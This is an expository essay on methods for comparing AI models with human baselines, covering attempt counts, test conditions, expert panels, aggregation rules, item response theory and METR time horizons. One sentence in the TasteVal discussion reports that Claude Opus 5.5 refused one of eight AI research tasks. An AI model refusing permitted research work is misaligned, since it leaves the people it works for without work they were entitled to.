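In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) show how much extra attempts can help. They recruited 1,729 people online to solve ARC puzzles, in which people work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Each person had up to three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether their solution was right. On the harder of the two sets, people had solved 47.8% of puzzles after one attempt, 60.2% after two and 64.2% after three.

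The best AI system in the comparison, based on GPT-4o, solved 42.0% of the same set with two attempts. People were 18 points ahead after their second attempt, but comparing their first attempt with the system's two would reduce that lead to 6 points. Another paper on these puzzles, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), counts only the first attempt for both people and models, which also keeps the comparison even.

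Even the meaning of "attempt" is unclear for a model. The GPT-4o system generated about 8,000 candidate programs and chose what to submit by a vote among them. People also try out ideas before they submit, but surely not thousands.

Extra attempts raise scores even more on a multiple-choice exam. A candidate who knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options has an expected score of 70% with one attempt per question, 80% with two and 90% with three.

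### Identical conditions or normal ones

Researchers disagree about whether people and models should take a test under identical conditions or under conditions suited to each. Those who favor identical conditions argue that any difference in scores must then come from the test takers. The questions, answer options and marking are the easiest conditions to keep the same, and there is rarely a good reason to let them differ.

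*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that human participants often get instructions and practice trials, while models get neither. For example, LeGris and colleagues' participants solved a practice puzzle and passed a quiz on the instructions before they began. To make conditions more alike, researchers could give a model the same instructions and a worked example.

The case for different conditions starts from the distinction between competence, what someone can do, and performance, what they do on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who knows the material but fails an exam because of anxiety. Models have their own obstacles, such as an unfamiliar answer format. *Just aware enough* (2026) describes the psychologist Chaz Firestone's view that a fair comparison must account for the particular constraints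 on machines. Nominally identical conditions may then hold back one side much more than the other.

It can be hard to decide which test conditions are fair, as a dispute about reading comprehension shows. An earlier study had found that people were about 90% accurate on short puzzles about who did what to whom, well ahead of language models. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, gave the same puzzles to 120 new participants. The half who could reread the statement while answering scored 85.2%, and the half who could not scored 73.0%. GPT-4 scored 81%, between the two groups.

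Goldberg and colleagues consider the test without rereading more natural and conclude that the earlier study overestimated human performance. Their experiment clearly shows that rereading affects scores, but their choice of the fairer condition is less convincing, because a language model still has the whole statement available when it processes the question. People who can look back are in a more similar position. The choice makes no difference for o1, the newer OpenAI model they tested, which got every puzzle right.

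The right test conditions depend on the claim researchers want to make. To compare what people and models know, it makes sense to give both the same access to reference materials and enough time to finish. To find out which would do a job better, researchers should let each use its usual tools and working time, and report how long each took and how much each cost.

An invented example shows why the two kinds of test need separate results. Suppose lawyers and a model answer the same questions on tax law, first from memory and then with a legal database:

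| Condition | Lawyers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 65% | 75% |
| With a legal database | 85% | 88% |

The model leads the lawyers by 10 points when both work from memory and by 3 when both use the database. If a paper compared the model's score with the database to the lawyers' scores from memory, the model would appear to lead by 23 points. If it compared the model's score from memory to the lawyers' scores with the database, the model would appear to trail by 10.

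## Panels of recruited experts

Researchers who recruit their own experts can decide who takes part and under what conditions, which isn't possible with scores from a past exam. But expert panels are usually small, and each decision in building one can move the human score by many points.

### Deciding who is an expert

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) compared AI agents with biologists on three molecular biology tasks. Participants needed a doctorate in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. They also needed at least a year of relevant laboratory work and, because they had to submit code, two years of Python programming. The researchers checked everyone's CV.

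These requirements exclude many good biologists who can't program. They also don't guarantee good programming. Several participants' answers contained coding errors, so the scores partly reflect skill in Python. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on who counts as an expert and that other groups would score differently.

A panel's expertise can also depend on where its members are recruited. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest in which teams attempted problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. A subject expert could be someone who had a graduate degree, or was a doctoral student, in the field they had listed as their preferred area. Most teams were about half experts and half undergraduates. The teams came largely from Boston, where few mathematicians specialise in analysis, the branch that grew out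 of calculus, so the contest may have underestimated what mathematicians elsewhere could do on analysis problems.

A short qualifying test would show more directly than a degree whether someone can do the work. It would also raise the human score by excluding weaker candidates. If only a quarter passed, for example, the baseline would describe the best quarter of the applicants, so researchers who use such a test should report how many people failed.

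Another way to check that expertise matters is to test a second group without it. GPQA, a widely used test of graduate-level science, has baselines for both experts and non-experts. *All evaluations*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis' list of the tests it runs, gives scores of 65% for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts, even though the non-experts could search the web. Adjusted for guessing among the four options, these scores correspond to knowing about 53% of the answers for experts and about 12% for non-experts.

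The large gap is good evidence that the questions require specialist knowledge. If non-experts with a search engine had scored 60%, the experts' 65% would have been an unimpressive standard for a model to beat.

Artificial Analysis gives these scores in its description of GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard questions, but other summaries give them for the full set. Experts' accuracy on the subset could be quite different, depending on how the organisers selected the questions.

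That uncertainty no longer matters much when comparing experts with the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads the subset with 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, updated in September 2026, so even a perfect expert would be only nine questions ahead. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

### Matching people to questions

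A well-qualified expert can still lack the right background for a particular question. *SciPredict* tried to give participants questions in their own specialisms, but some matches look loose. It lists zoology among the backgrounds of people assigned to questions on particle physics and lasers. A zoologist might also have trained in physics, but the paper's list of fields doesn't show it.

The experts predicted about 20% of the experimental outcomes correctly, compared with 14% to 26% for the 15 models. The experts scored 26.00% in physics, 23.15% in biology and 8.82% in chemistry. Poor matching of experts to questions could have lowered the chemistry score, but the models also tended to do worst in chemistry, so harder questions are probably part of the reason.

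The exact percentages fit 26 correct answers out of 100 in physics, 47 out of 203 in biology and 9 out of 102 in chemistry, or 82 correct out of the benchmark's 405 questions. So it looks as if one person answered each question, and each of the roughly 39 participants answered about ten.

Collecting one expert answer per question is an efficient way to estimate specialists' average accuracy. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 405), or about 2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 16% to 24%. Only models near the top or bottom of the 14% to 26% range could differ clearly from the experts. However, with a single answer per question, a mistake could mean either that the question was hard or that the expert was unsuitable. A second answer to each question would help separate the two, at twice the cost.

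The experts on the panel also rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their own ratings. A scientist deciding which experiments to skip would therefore have good reason to prefer the experts' predictions, even though the best models were right slightly more often overall.

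### Time, tools and pay

Liu and colleagues gave participants up to five hours per biology task and paid $200 per completed task, or $40 an hour for someone who used the full time. Payment depended on reasonable effort, not the score. The experts averaged 33%, 22% and 20% on the three tasks.

The researchers suspect the experts could have done better. The study required code because it suited AI agents, but biologists would often use specialised design software or do some of the work by hand. The researchers also think feedback after the first task would have led some participants to spend less time on background research and more on checking their answers. They recommend letting people use their usual tools, even when the AI agents have different ones.

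In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) spent far more on each participant. Their benchmark has eight AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. The person or model being tested designs a series of experiments and interprets the results, with up to 40 hours of computing time on one high-end chip. A separate AI agent writes all the code, so good scientists don't lose marks for programming errors.

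The 24 human researchers had experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and wrote a short literature review. They then worked for a median of 67 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn put the average cost of a human attempt at $9,123, including salary at $119 an hour and computing time. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282. The 24 human attempts cost about $219,000 in total.

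Even these experts needed time to get used to the format. An automatic monitor rejected experiment descriptions that left out important details, and it rejected people's descriptions at a 69% lower rate in the last ten hours of computing time than in the first ten. Rejections used no computing time, but a practice task could have saved the participants some effort.

### Preventing hidden AI use

Participants who secretly ask a chatbot for answers can greatly inflate the human baseline. Suppose 12 experts would average 37% unaided, but two of them submit answers from a model that scores 100%. The reported human average would be (10 × 37 + 2 × 100) / 12, or 47.5%.

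Liu and colleagues told participants not to use AI. They checked by using the screenshot feature of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and by comparing submissions with answers from AI models.

Neither check is foolproof. Screenshots of a work computer don't show what someone is doing on their phone. Comparing answers works better for long, open-ended work than for multiple-choice questions, where a person and a model will give the same answer whenever both are correct. Shared unusual mistakes are stronger evidence of copying. Testing people in a supervised room is probably safest, but it makes specialists who live far away harder to recruit.

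A complete ban on AI isn't always necessary. Jaffe and Sherburn banned it for designing experiments and interpreting results, the skills they wanted to measure, but gave people and models the same AI agent to write the code. As more professionals use AI every day, a baseline without it also becomes less representative of their normal work. Researchers could test a second group of experts with AI to see how much it helps.

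### Twelve accountants and a perfect score

The company Mercor set out to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the models did so well alone that there was no room for improvement. Mercor therefore compared them with accountants working without AI. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reports that 12 licensed accountants averaged about 37% on four tasks, with scores ranging from 0% to about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 of its attempts. Most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours, while each of the model's took under ten minutes.

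Each task simulated closing a company's books at the end of a month. Participants had to find the right numbers in the company's working files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

Mercor has a commercial interest in the subject. It recruits professionals to train and test AI models, and says it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Evidence that models can do skilled work could help it attract customers. But Barton is open about the study's weaknesses and says the company considered not publishing the results because people might misinterpret them.

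The study's most serious weakness is its narrow tasks. They were simplified versions of tasks that Mercor had designed to defeat AI models, with realistic but easily missed requirements. These built on one another, so one overlooked number could ruin a participant's score. The tasks also rewarded careful searching and close attention to instructions, which are strengths of current models. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and no previous knowledge of the company, and the study didn't test how well they dealt with clients.

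The task writers had expected junior accountants to average 30% and mid-level accountants 55%. Barton calls the participants juniors, and the panel's 37% was slightly above the estimate for that group. But the participants averaged about five and a half years of experience, which some firms would consider mid-level, and by that standard they scored much lower than expected.

Barton reasonably concludes that frontier models are faster and more accurate than junior accountants on medium-length, well-defined tasks, but that this doesn't make accountants replaceable. Mercor (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5 reached only 56% on the harder benchmark from which the tasks came, with a budget of $50 per attempt.

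The study also estimates that accountants cost $10.35 for each marking criterion they met, 49 times the model's $0.21. This ratio reflects the accountants' pay and speed as well as their accuracy. If they had met every criterion in the same time, they would have cost roughly $3.83 per criterion (37% of $10.35), still 18 times as much as the model.

### Turning several answers into one score

The four most recent panels differ in how many people attempted each item and in their aggregation rules:

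| Panel | People | Attempts per item | Rule | Human score | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, first task | 12 | 12 | Average | 33% | 100% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Predicting experiments | About 39 | Apparently 1 | Share correct | 20% | 26% (best of 15 models) |
| AI research | 24 | 3 on average | Best attempt | 1.00 | 1.14 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Accounting | 12 | Up to 12 | Average | 37% | 100% (Claude Opus 5) |

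On the AI research scale, 0 is a naive solution and 1 is the best human attempt.

The choice of rule can change a human score considerably. Suppose five experts answer questions with two options, and each is right 80% of the time. Their average score is 80%. If they take a majority vote and their mistakes are independent, the panel is right whenever at least three of them are right:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

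The terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five experts are right. There are 10 ways to choose which three are right and 5 ways to choose which four.

The vote raises the score from 80% to 94% because three of the five experts rarely miss the same question. If all five make the same mistakes, voting gains nothing. Between these cases, suppose 10% of the questions contain a trap that fools everyone, and each expert answers eight out of nine of the rest correctly. Each expert still scores 80%, but the majority scores 89% rather than 94%.

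Voting can lower the score when most people are wrong. If each of five experts is right 40% of the time, the majority answer is right 32% of the time.

Experts can't easily vote on open-ended work such as a series of experiments, so researchers may use the best attempt instead. The better of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. If scores follow a bell curve, the gap averages 1.13 standard deviations, so the better score averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. The last column of this table assumes a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

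| Attempts | Best attempt above the mean, in standard deviations | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 17.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 23.1 |

A still more generous rule counts a question as solved if anyone on the panel solved it. In a team contest like the one on FrontierMath, the combined score under this rule can be far above the average team's score. Suppose eight teams each solve 20% of the problems. If they all solve the same ones, the combined score is also 20%. If their successes are independent, it is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. The combined score shows which problems people can solve at all, but it doesn't measure how well any single team did.

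The best models now score so high on FrontierMath's hardest problems (tier 4) that the rule for combining people's answers hardly matters. Claude Fable 5 reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra. A human panel could therefore lead Astra by at most two points under any rule.

### When the rule decides who wins

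For a model with a less extreme score, the aggregation rule can decide whether people or AI come out ahead. Suppose the same five experts answer 100 two-option questions, their mistakes are independent, and a model scores 90%:

| Rule | Expected human score | Model's result |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 80% | 10 points ahead |
| Best of the five | About 85% | 5 points ahead |
| Majority vote | 94% | 4 points behind |
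| At least one expert right | Over 99.9% | 10 points behind |

All five experts have the same ability in this example, so the best one scores 85% only through luck.

The experts' average score shows whether a model would do better than a typical expert working alone. The panel's majority vote suits the comparison better if the alternative to the model is a committee, such as a group of doctors who discuss difficult cases. Researchers could also take a majority vote across five runs of the model, but this would probably improve its score less than voting improves the panel's, because the model's runs tend to share mistakes.

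On the first biology task, whether a model outperforms the experts depends on which expert score it is compared with. The experts averaged 33%, but the published average, standard error and model percentiles together imply that seven of the 12 scored about zero, four about 75% and one 100%, so none scored near the average. Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download, scored 75%, which is more than twice the experts' average but 25 points below the best expert's score.

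As Liu and colleagues emphasise, every model beat the median expert on the tasks they tested. But the median expert scored about zero on the first task, so almost any partial success would have been enough there. Their published percentiles are more informative, because they show that the weaker models outscored only seven of the 12 experts.

In the AI research study, Jaffe and Sherburn compared the best human attempt at each task with the average of a model's six runs, which favoured people. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of about three human attempts per task would typically be 0.85 standard deviations above the average expert. Claude Opus 5.5 still came out ahead on the seven tasks it did not refuse. It also needed less than half the computing time to reach a comparable result (a "compute multiplier" of 2.30). Because the comparison favoured people, this is good evidence that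 the model outperforms a typical member of the panel.

The choice of human baseline matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.92, slightly below the best human attempts. Human performance varied widely. If the experts' scores on a typical task had a standard deviation of 0.3, their average would be about 0.75, well below the model's score.

### What a small panel can establish

A dozen experts are enough to detect a very large gap. Even if the accountants' scores had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the margin of error for their average would be about 19 points. The average for similar accountants would then be between roughly 18% and 56%, far below the model's 100%.

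The same panel can't show that the model is better than every accountant. A random group of 12 has a 54% chance of including nobody from the top 5% of the profession (0.95¹²). None of the participants scored 100%, but as many as 22% of similar accountants might be able to, since a random group of 12 would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.78¹²).

Small panels also make it hard to measure a model's modest lead over experts. On the second biology task, 13 experts averaged 22% with a standard error of 7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 37%. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest model with a reported score on that task, scored 39%. It was probably better than the average expert, but it outscored only seven of the 13.

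Published intervals sometimes leave out the uncertainty in the human score. Jaffe and Sherburn give a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37 for Claude Opus 5.5's compute multiplier of 2.30. They calculated it by resampling the tasks and the models' runs but kept the human results fixed. A different panel of 24 researchers would have produced different best attempts, so the true uncertainty is larger. Because 1.15 is only just above parity, a somewhat stronger panel might have made the result inconclusive.

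Researchers with a limited budget also have to choose between covering more questions and comparing people with one another. If they can afford 400 answers, 40 specialists could each answer a different set of ten questions, which would cover a large part of a benchmark and give a good estimate of specialists' average accuracy. If 20 specialists all answered the same 20 questions instead, they would cover much less of the benchmark, but the results would show how much the specialists differ and how many of them a model outscores.

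## Baselines calibrated on many people

A panel of a dozen experts can show that a model is far ahead of people or far behind them, but it can't show precisely where the model ranks among them. Doing so requires results from hundreds or thousands of people, and the cheapest source is an exam they have already taken.

### Success rates for each question

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Polishing Every Facet of the GEM*, collected 1,524 multiple-choice questions on Korean grammar from four official exams. For two of the exams, the university entrance exam and a national achievement test, an education company had published the share of correct answers to each question, based on more than 10,000 responses. The researchers found no such figures for the other two, a high-school qualification exam and a civil service exam, so they recruited people and collected at least ten answers per question.

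People averaged 63.0%. The only one of the 27 models to beat them was OpenAI's o1-preview, with 81.0%, and its lead depended heavily on the topic:

| Topic | People | o1-preview | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonology (sounds) | 66.7% | 71.8% | 5 |
| Syntax | 64.8% | 80.1% | 15 |
| Semantics | 70.8% | 89.4% | 19 |
| Morphology (word forms) | 57.0% | 79.5% | 23 |
| Spelling and other norms | 54.3% | 79.1% | 25 |

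Kim and colleagues suggest that people did relatively well on phonology because they can recall how a word sounds, while the models had only text. The newest models tested date from early 2025, so the gap may have changed since then.

The two kinds of human data differ greatly in precision. If 60% of people can answer a question, a success rate estimated from ten answers has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, compared with half a point for 10,000 answers. Much of that error averages out over hundreds of questions, but the ten-person figures are too rough to show which individual questions people find hard.

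Success rates also don't show how examinees' total scores vary. If half of the examinees get each question right on a ten-question test, the average score is 5. If every answer is an independent coin toss, most people score close to 5, and a model that scores 7 beats about 83% of them. If half the examinees get every question right and the other half get none right, the same model beats only 50%. Calculating percentiles requires each examinee's total score, which exam boards often keep private.

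Published student averages can be even less suitable as a baseline. *LLMzSzŁ* (Jassem, Ciesiółka and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of almost 19,000 questions from Polish national exams. It tested models only on closed questions, which have fixed answer options, but the published student scores also cover open questions. In high-school biology, the students' average fell from 43% in 2015 to 26% in 2023, while the models' score rose to 77%. Jassem and colleagues think the open questions may have become harder. If so, part of the 51-point gap in 2023 exists because the students and models took different tests.

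Comparing a model's score on one type of question with students' average across all types can even reverse their ranking. If students average 60% on closed questions and 20% on open ones, and each type is worth half the marks, their published average is 40%. A model that scores 50% on the closed questions appears to lead by 10 points but is 10 points behind the students on those questions.

For Poland's professional exams, the public data include only the number of people who passed. As with the bar exam, estimating the average score from the pass rate requires assuming how widely scores are spread. If 84% of candidates pass an exam with a pass mark of 50%, the average is about one standard deviation above the pass mark. The average would be 60% if the standard deviation is 10 points and 70% if it is 20.

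### A model among real applicants

Examiners can avoid these problems by marking a model's test along with everyone else's. Dahl and Martínez (2026) arranged this with five leading American law reviews, which are academic journals edited by students, in *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*. Applicants to these journals take a test on the *Bluebook*, a manual of more than 500 pages on how to format legal citations. OpenAI's o3 took four of the tests and GPT-5 took one. Each journal used its usual marking scheme and, where possible, didn't tell the markers which test was the model's.

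The last column of this table follows from the published ranks.

| School | Applicants | Rank of last successful applicant | Model's rank | Applicants below the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 291 | 58th | 131st | About 55% |
| 2 | 157 | 55th | 133rd | About 16% |
| 3 | 119 | 60th | 119th | 1% at most |
| 4 | 85 | 45th | 44th | About 49% |
| 5 | Not reported | 32nd | Below 32nd | Unknown |

At four schools, the model scored below every successful applicant. At School 4, it beat one successful applicant but would still have missed the journal's separate minimum for citation skills. Dahl and Martínez conclude that the models fell far short of human performance, which is fair if the comparison is with successful applicants. Among all applicants, the model was around the middle at two schools and at or near the bottom at another.

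These ranks are more informative than a single human average because a reader can choose the comparison group. But they can't show why the model did so much better at School 1 than at School 3. The applicants at School 3 may have been stronger, or its test may have suited the model less. Dahl and Martínez note that the model did better on tests with more general proofreading and worse on those that focused on footnotes.

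### Separating ability from difficulty

Item response theory is a set of statistical methods for separating how able people are from how hard their questions were. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the probability that a person answers an item correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, when ability is one unit above difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, and 27% when ability is one unit below.

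Real items also differ in how sharply they separate strong candidates from weak ones, and people can guess. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) gives the fuller formula:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The discrimination parameter, a, controls how quickly the probability of a correct answer rises with ability. The guessing parameter, c, is the success rate of someone with very little ability, or about 25% on a four-option question.

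| θ − b | Rasch model | With a = 2 | With c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 80% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| −1 | 27% | 12% | 45% |

Researchers estimate all these numbers from a large table of people's answers. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they have to choose both. They often set the examinees' average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, which makes it easy to turn an ability into a percentile.

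Examinees don't all need to answer the same questions. An exam board might write 300 questions and give each person 30, of which ten go to everyone. The board can use the shared questions to compare the strength of different groups, and then tell whether a low success rate on the other 20 reflects hard questions or weak examinees. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) describes how educational testers use difficulty estimates to compare scores from different versions of an exam.

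An invented example shows how this changes a ranking. Anna answers ten easy items (b = −1) and gets seven right. Ben answers ten hard items (b = 1) and gets five right. Under the Rasch model, the best estimate of a person's ability is the items' difficulty plus the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. That is −1 + ln(7/3), or about −0.15, for Anna and 1 + ln(5/5), or 1, for Ben. So Ben is at about the 84th percentile and Anna at the 44th, although her raw score is higher.

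### Placing a model on the human scale

Researchers can place a model on the same scale by keeping the difficulties they estimated from people and finding the ability that best fits the model's answers. If a model gets eight of Ben's ten questions right, its estimated ability is 1 + ln(8/2), or 2.39, which is at the 99th percentile of the examinees.

An ability estimate based on ten questions is very uncertain. Its standard error is about 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of questions and p is the chance of getting each one right. Here it is 1 / √(10 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 0.79, so the model could be anywhere from about the 80th percentile to almost the top. If it got 80 of 100 such questions right, the range would be from the 97th percentile to above the 99th.

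*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) reports that in 2016 researchers calibrated a test of text understanding on people and used it to compare language software with the human population. Most recent work calibrates items on other models instead. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), for example, scores new models using fixed item difficulties and discriminations estimated from earlier models' answers. The resulting scale can rank models accurately, but it includes no human scores.

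Cost is probably part of the reason. Estimating the difficulty of one item with a standard error of 0.2 requires answers from roughly 125 people, because if p is the proportion who answer correctly and p × (1 − p) is about 0.2, the standard error is 1 / √(125 × 0.2) = 0.2. For the 769 quantum science questions that Minami and colleagues collected, that would be about 96,000 answers, which would cost $1.9 million at 12 minutes each and $100 an hour. Estimating a model's overall position requires far fewer answers, since errors in the individual difficulties partly cancel out, but a large exam provides this information routinely.

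Once an item bank is ready, a test can use fewer questions. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a second phase, adaptive testing, in which software updates its estimate of the test taker's ability after each answer and uses it to choose the next question. The most informative question is one the test taker has a 50% chance of getting right, because the information from an answer is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. This product is 0.25 at p = 50% but only 0.0475 at p = 95%, so one question at 50% gives about as much information as five at 95%.

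An exam can be too easy to measure a strong model's ability. In *Alvorada-Bench*, o3 answered every languages question correctly on Brazil's 2024 university entrance exam. The formula then gives no upper limit for its ability, because a higher θ always makes a perfect score more likely. The exam can show that o3 is at or near the top of the human scale, but not how far above it o3 might be.

### Whether the same questions are hard for models

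All of this assumes that questions that are hard for people are also hard for models. Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GAOKAO-Eval* that this is false. They tested models on the 2024 Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, using only models released before the exam so that none could have seen the questions. Fifty-four experienced Gaokao examiners marked the written answers without knowing that they came from AI.

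If the Rasch model applied, an AI model's scores would fall steadily as the questions got harder. Lei and colleagues found that the scores barely depended on difficulty and varied a lot among questions of similar difficulty. The Rasch curve had an R² of about −0.22, which means that its predictions were worse than guessing the average score for every question.

This is a serious objection, but the evidence for it has two weaknesses. First, the difficulty ratings were based on teachers' judgements and a rating system that also used language models' judgements, not on students' results. The ratings agreed closely with those of human experts, but experts can misjudge what students will find hard.

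Second, Lei and colleagues compared the models with a theoretical human curve, not one fitted to real students. Individual students might not fit it closely either. If a student followed the Rasch model exactly and answered equal numbers of questions with success probabilities of 73%, 50% and 27%, even those correct probabilities would explain only about 14% of the variation, because each answer is either right or wrong. A low R² is therefore normal for one person's answers to right-or-wrong questions. It should be higher for questions with partial credit, though, and −0.22 is still worse than expected.

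Lei and colleagues got a better fit when they replaced the difficulty ratings with the amount of text o1 generated while reasoning about each question. But the R² was only 0.10, and the resulting scale would be calibrated on a model rather than on people.

Later studies have found anything from no relationship to a moderate one between how difficult questions are for models and for people. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared difficulties estimated from models' answers with several human-based measures and found little or no positive correlation in most datasets. Some of these measures, such as question length, are only rough guides to how people would do.

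Two other papers found a clearer link. *RIDE* (2025) found a rank correlation of −0.52 between people's difficulty ratings of mathematics problems and models' accuracy, so models tended to do worse on problems that people had rated harder. *HUME* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between people's actual scores on 19 language tasks and models' scores. That study compared whole tasks instead of single questions, so much of the random variation had already averaged out.

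*The Shared Word* (2026) reports results for individual Dutch word puzzles, each with three human judgements. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 17.8% of the puzzles for which all three judgements were wrong and 46.8% of those for which all three were right. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three were wrong. The researchers examined these puzzles and found no single cause.

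How hard people find an item only weakly predicts whether models will get it wrong. A model's percentile on a particular exam is valid even if its mistakes are unlike anyone else's, but the difference is a problem when researchers use some items to predict the model's rank on the rest, as adaptive tests do.

Researchers can check how large the problem is by estimating the model's ability separately from the easy and hard questions. Suppose it gets 80% of the easy questions (b = −1) and 70% of the hard ones (b = 1) right. Its estimated ability is 0.39 on the easy questions, at the 65th percentile, and 1.85 on the hard ones, at the 97th. A person who got 80% of the easy questions right would be expected to get only about 35% of the hard ones, so no single position on the human scale describes this model well.

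Researchers can also estimate several abilities for each test taker instead of one. Takayama and Shimizu cite a 2024 study that did this for 155 people and about 70 AI systems answering the same trivia-style questions. A model might then rank above nearly everyone in recalling facts but near the average in interpreting indirect clues. Separate estimates describe uneven abilities better, but they require more data and lose the convenience of a single rank.

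Calibrating with models instead of people does not solve the problem. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models can rank items by difficulty much as people do, but that this varies widely between subjects. It cites a Brazilian test of 1,031 items on which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty. Telling models to imitate weaker students has had limited success. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models were not necessarily better at judging what students would find hard, and tended to agree with one another instead.

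Simulated people can also be too capable and too alike. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) placed AI-generated personas on a computer-skills scale calibrated on real people. The personas averaged 2.7 with a standard deviation of 2.4, while real people averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 4.0. A model that matched the average persona would therefore score well above the average person.

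### Rating tasks by how long people take

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. A model with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

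To calculate the horizon, METR fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that this is a form of item response theory. In its simplest version, the formula is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the model's time horizon, t is the time a person needs and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, this is the Rasch model, with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on 73% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks, 27% of four-hour tasks and 12% of eight-hour tasks.

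Measuring ability in working time has an advantage over ordinary item response theory because the units have meaning outside the test. Most people can picture two hours of a programmer's work, but few could interpret an ability score of 1.85.

Nguyen and Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that the time humans take on a task is also a good guide overall to its difficulty for AI, which partly answers Lei and colleagues. One likely reason is that these tasks take from seconds to many hours, while questions on a school exam are much closer together in difficulty. It is easier to predict that a model will fail an eight-hour project than which of two exam questions it will get wrong.

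Tasks don't get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Some tasks are also much harder for a model than others, evidently for reasons other than how long they take people. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

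### Whose time METR measured

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Nguyen and Fithian report that about four people typically attempt each task.

Only successful attempts count towards a task's length. METR combines the times of these attempts with the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very long times than an ordinary average does. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours.

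If a fourth person gave up but would have finished after eight hours, including that time would raise the geometric mean by 41%, to 2.8 hours. Leaving out failures therefore makes both hard tasks and models' horizons look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong analysis, estimates that accounting for failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

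METR thinks an opposite bias probably makes its human times too long. The people it hires don't know the project, and an employee who already knew the code could finish sooner. METR suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

Incentives also affect the results. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, METR paid people extra for speed or success, and some failures occurred because people gave up. Someone who sees little chance of a bonus may sensibly stop early, so failing a long task doesn't prove that they couldn't do it.

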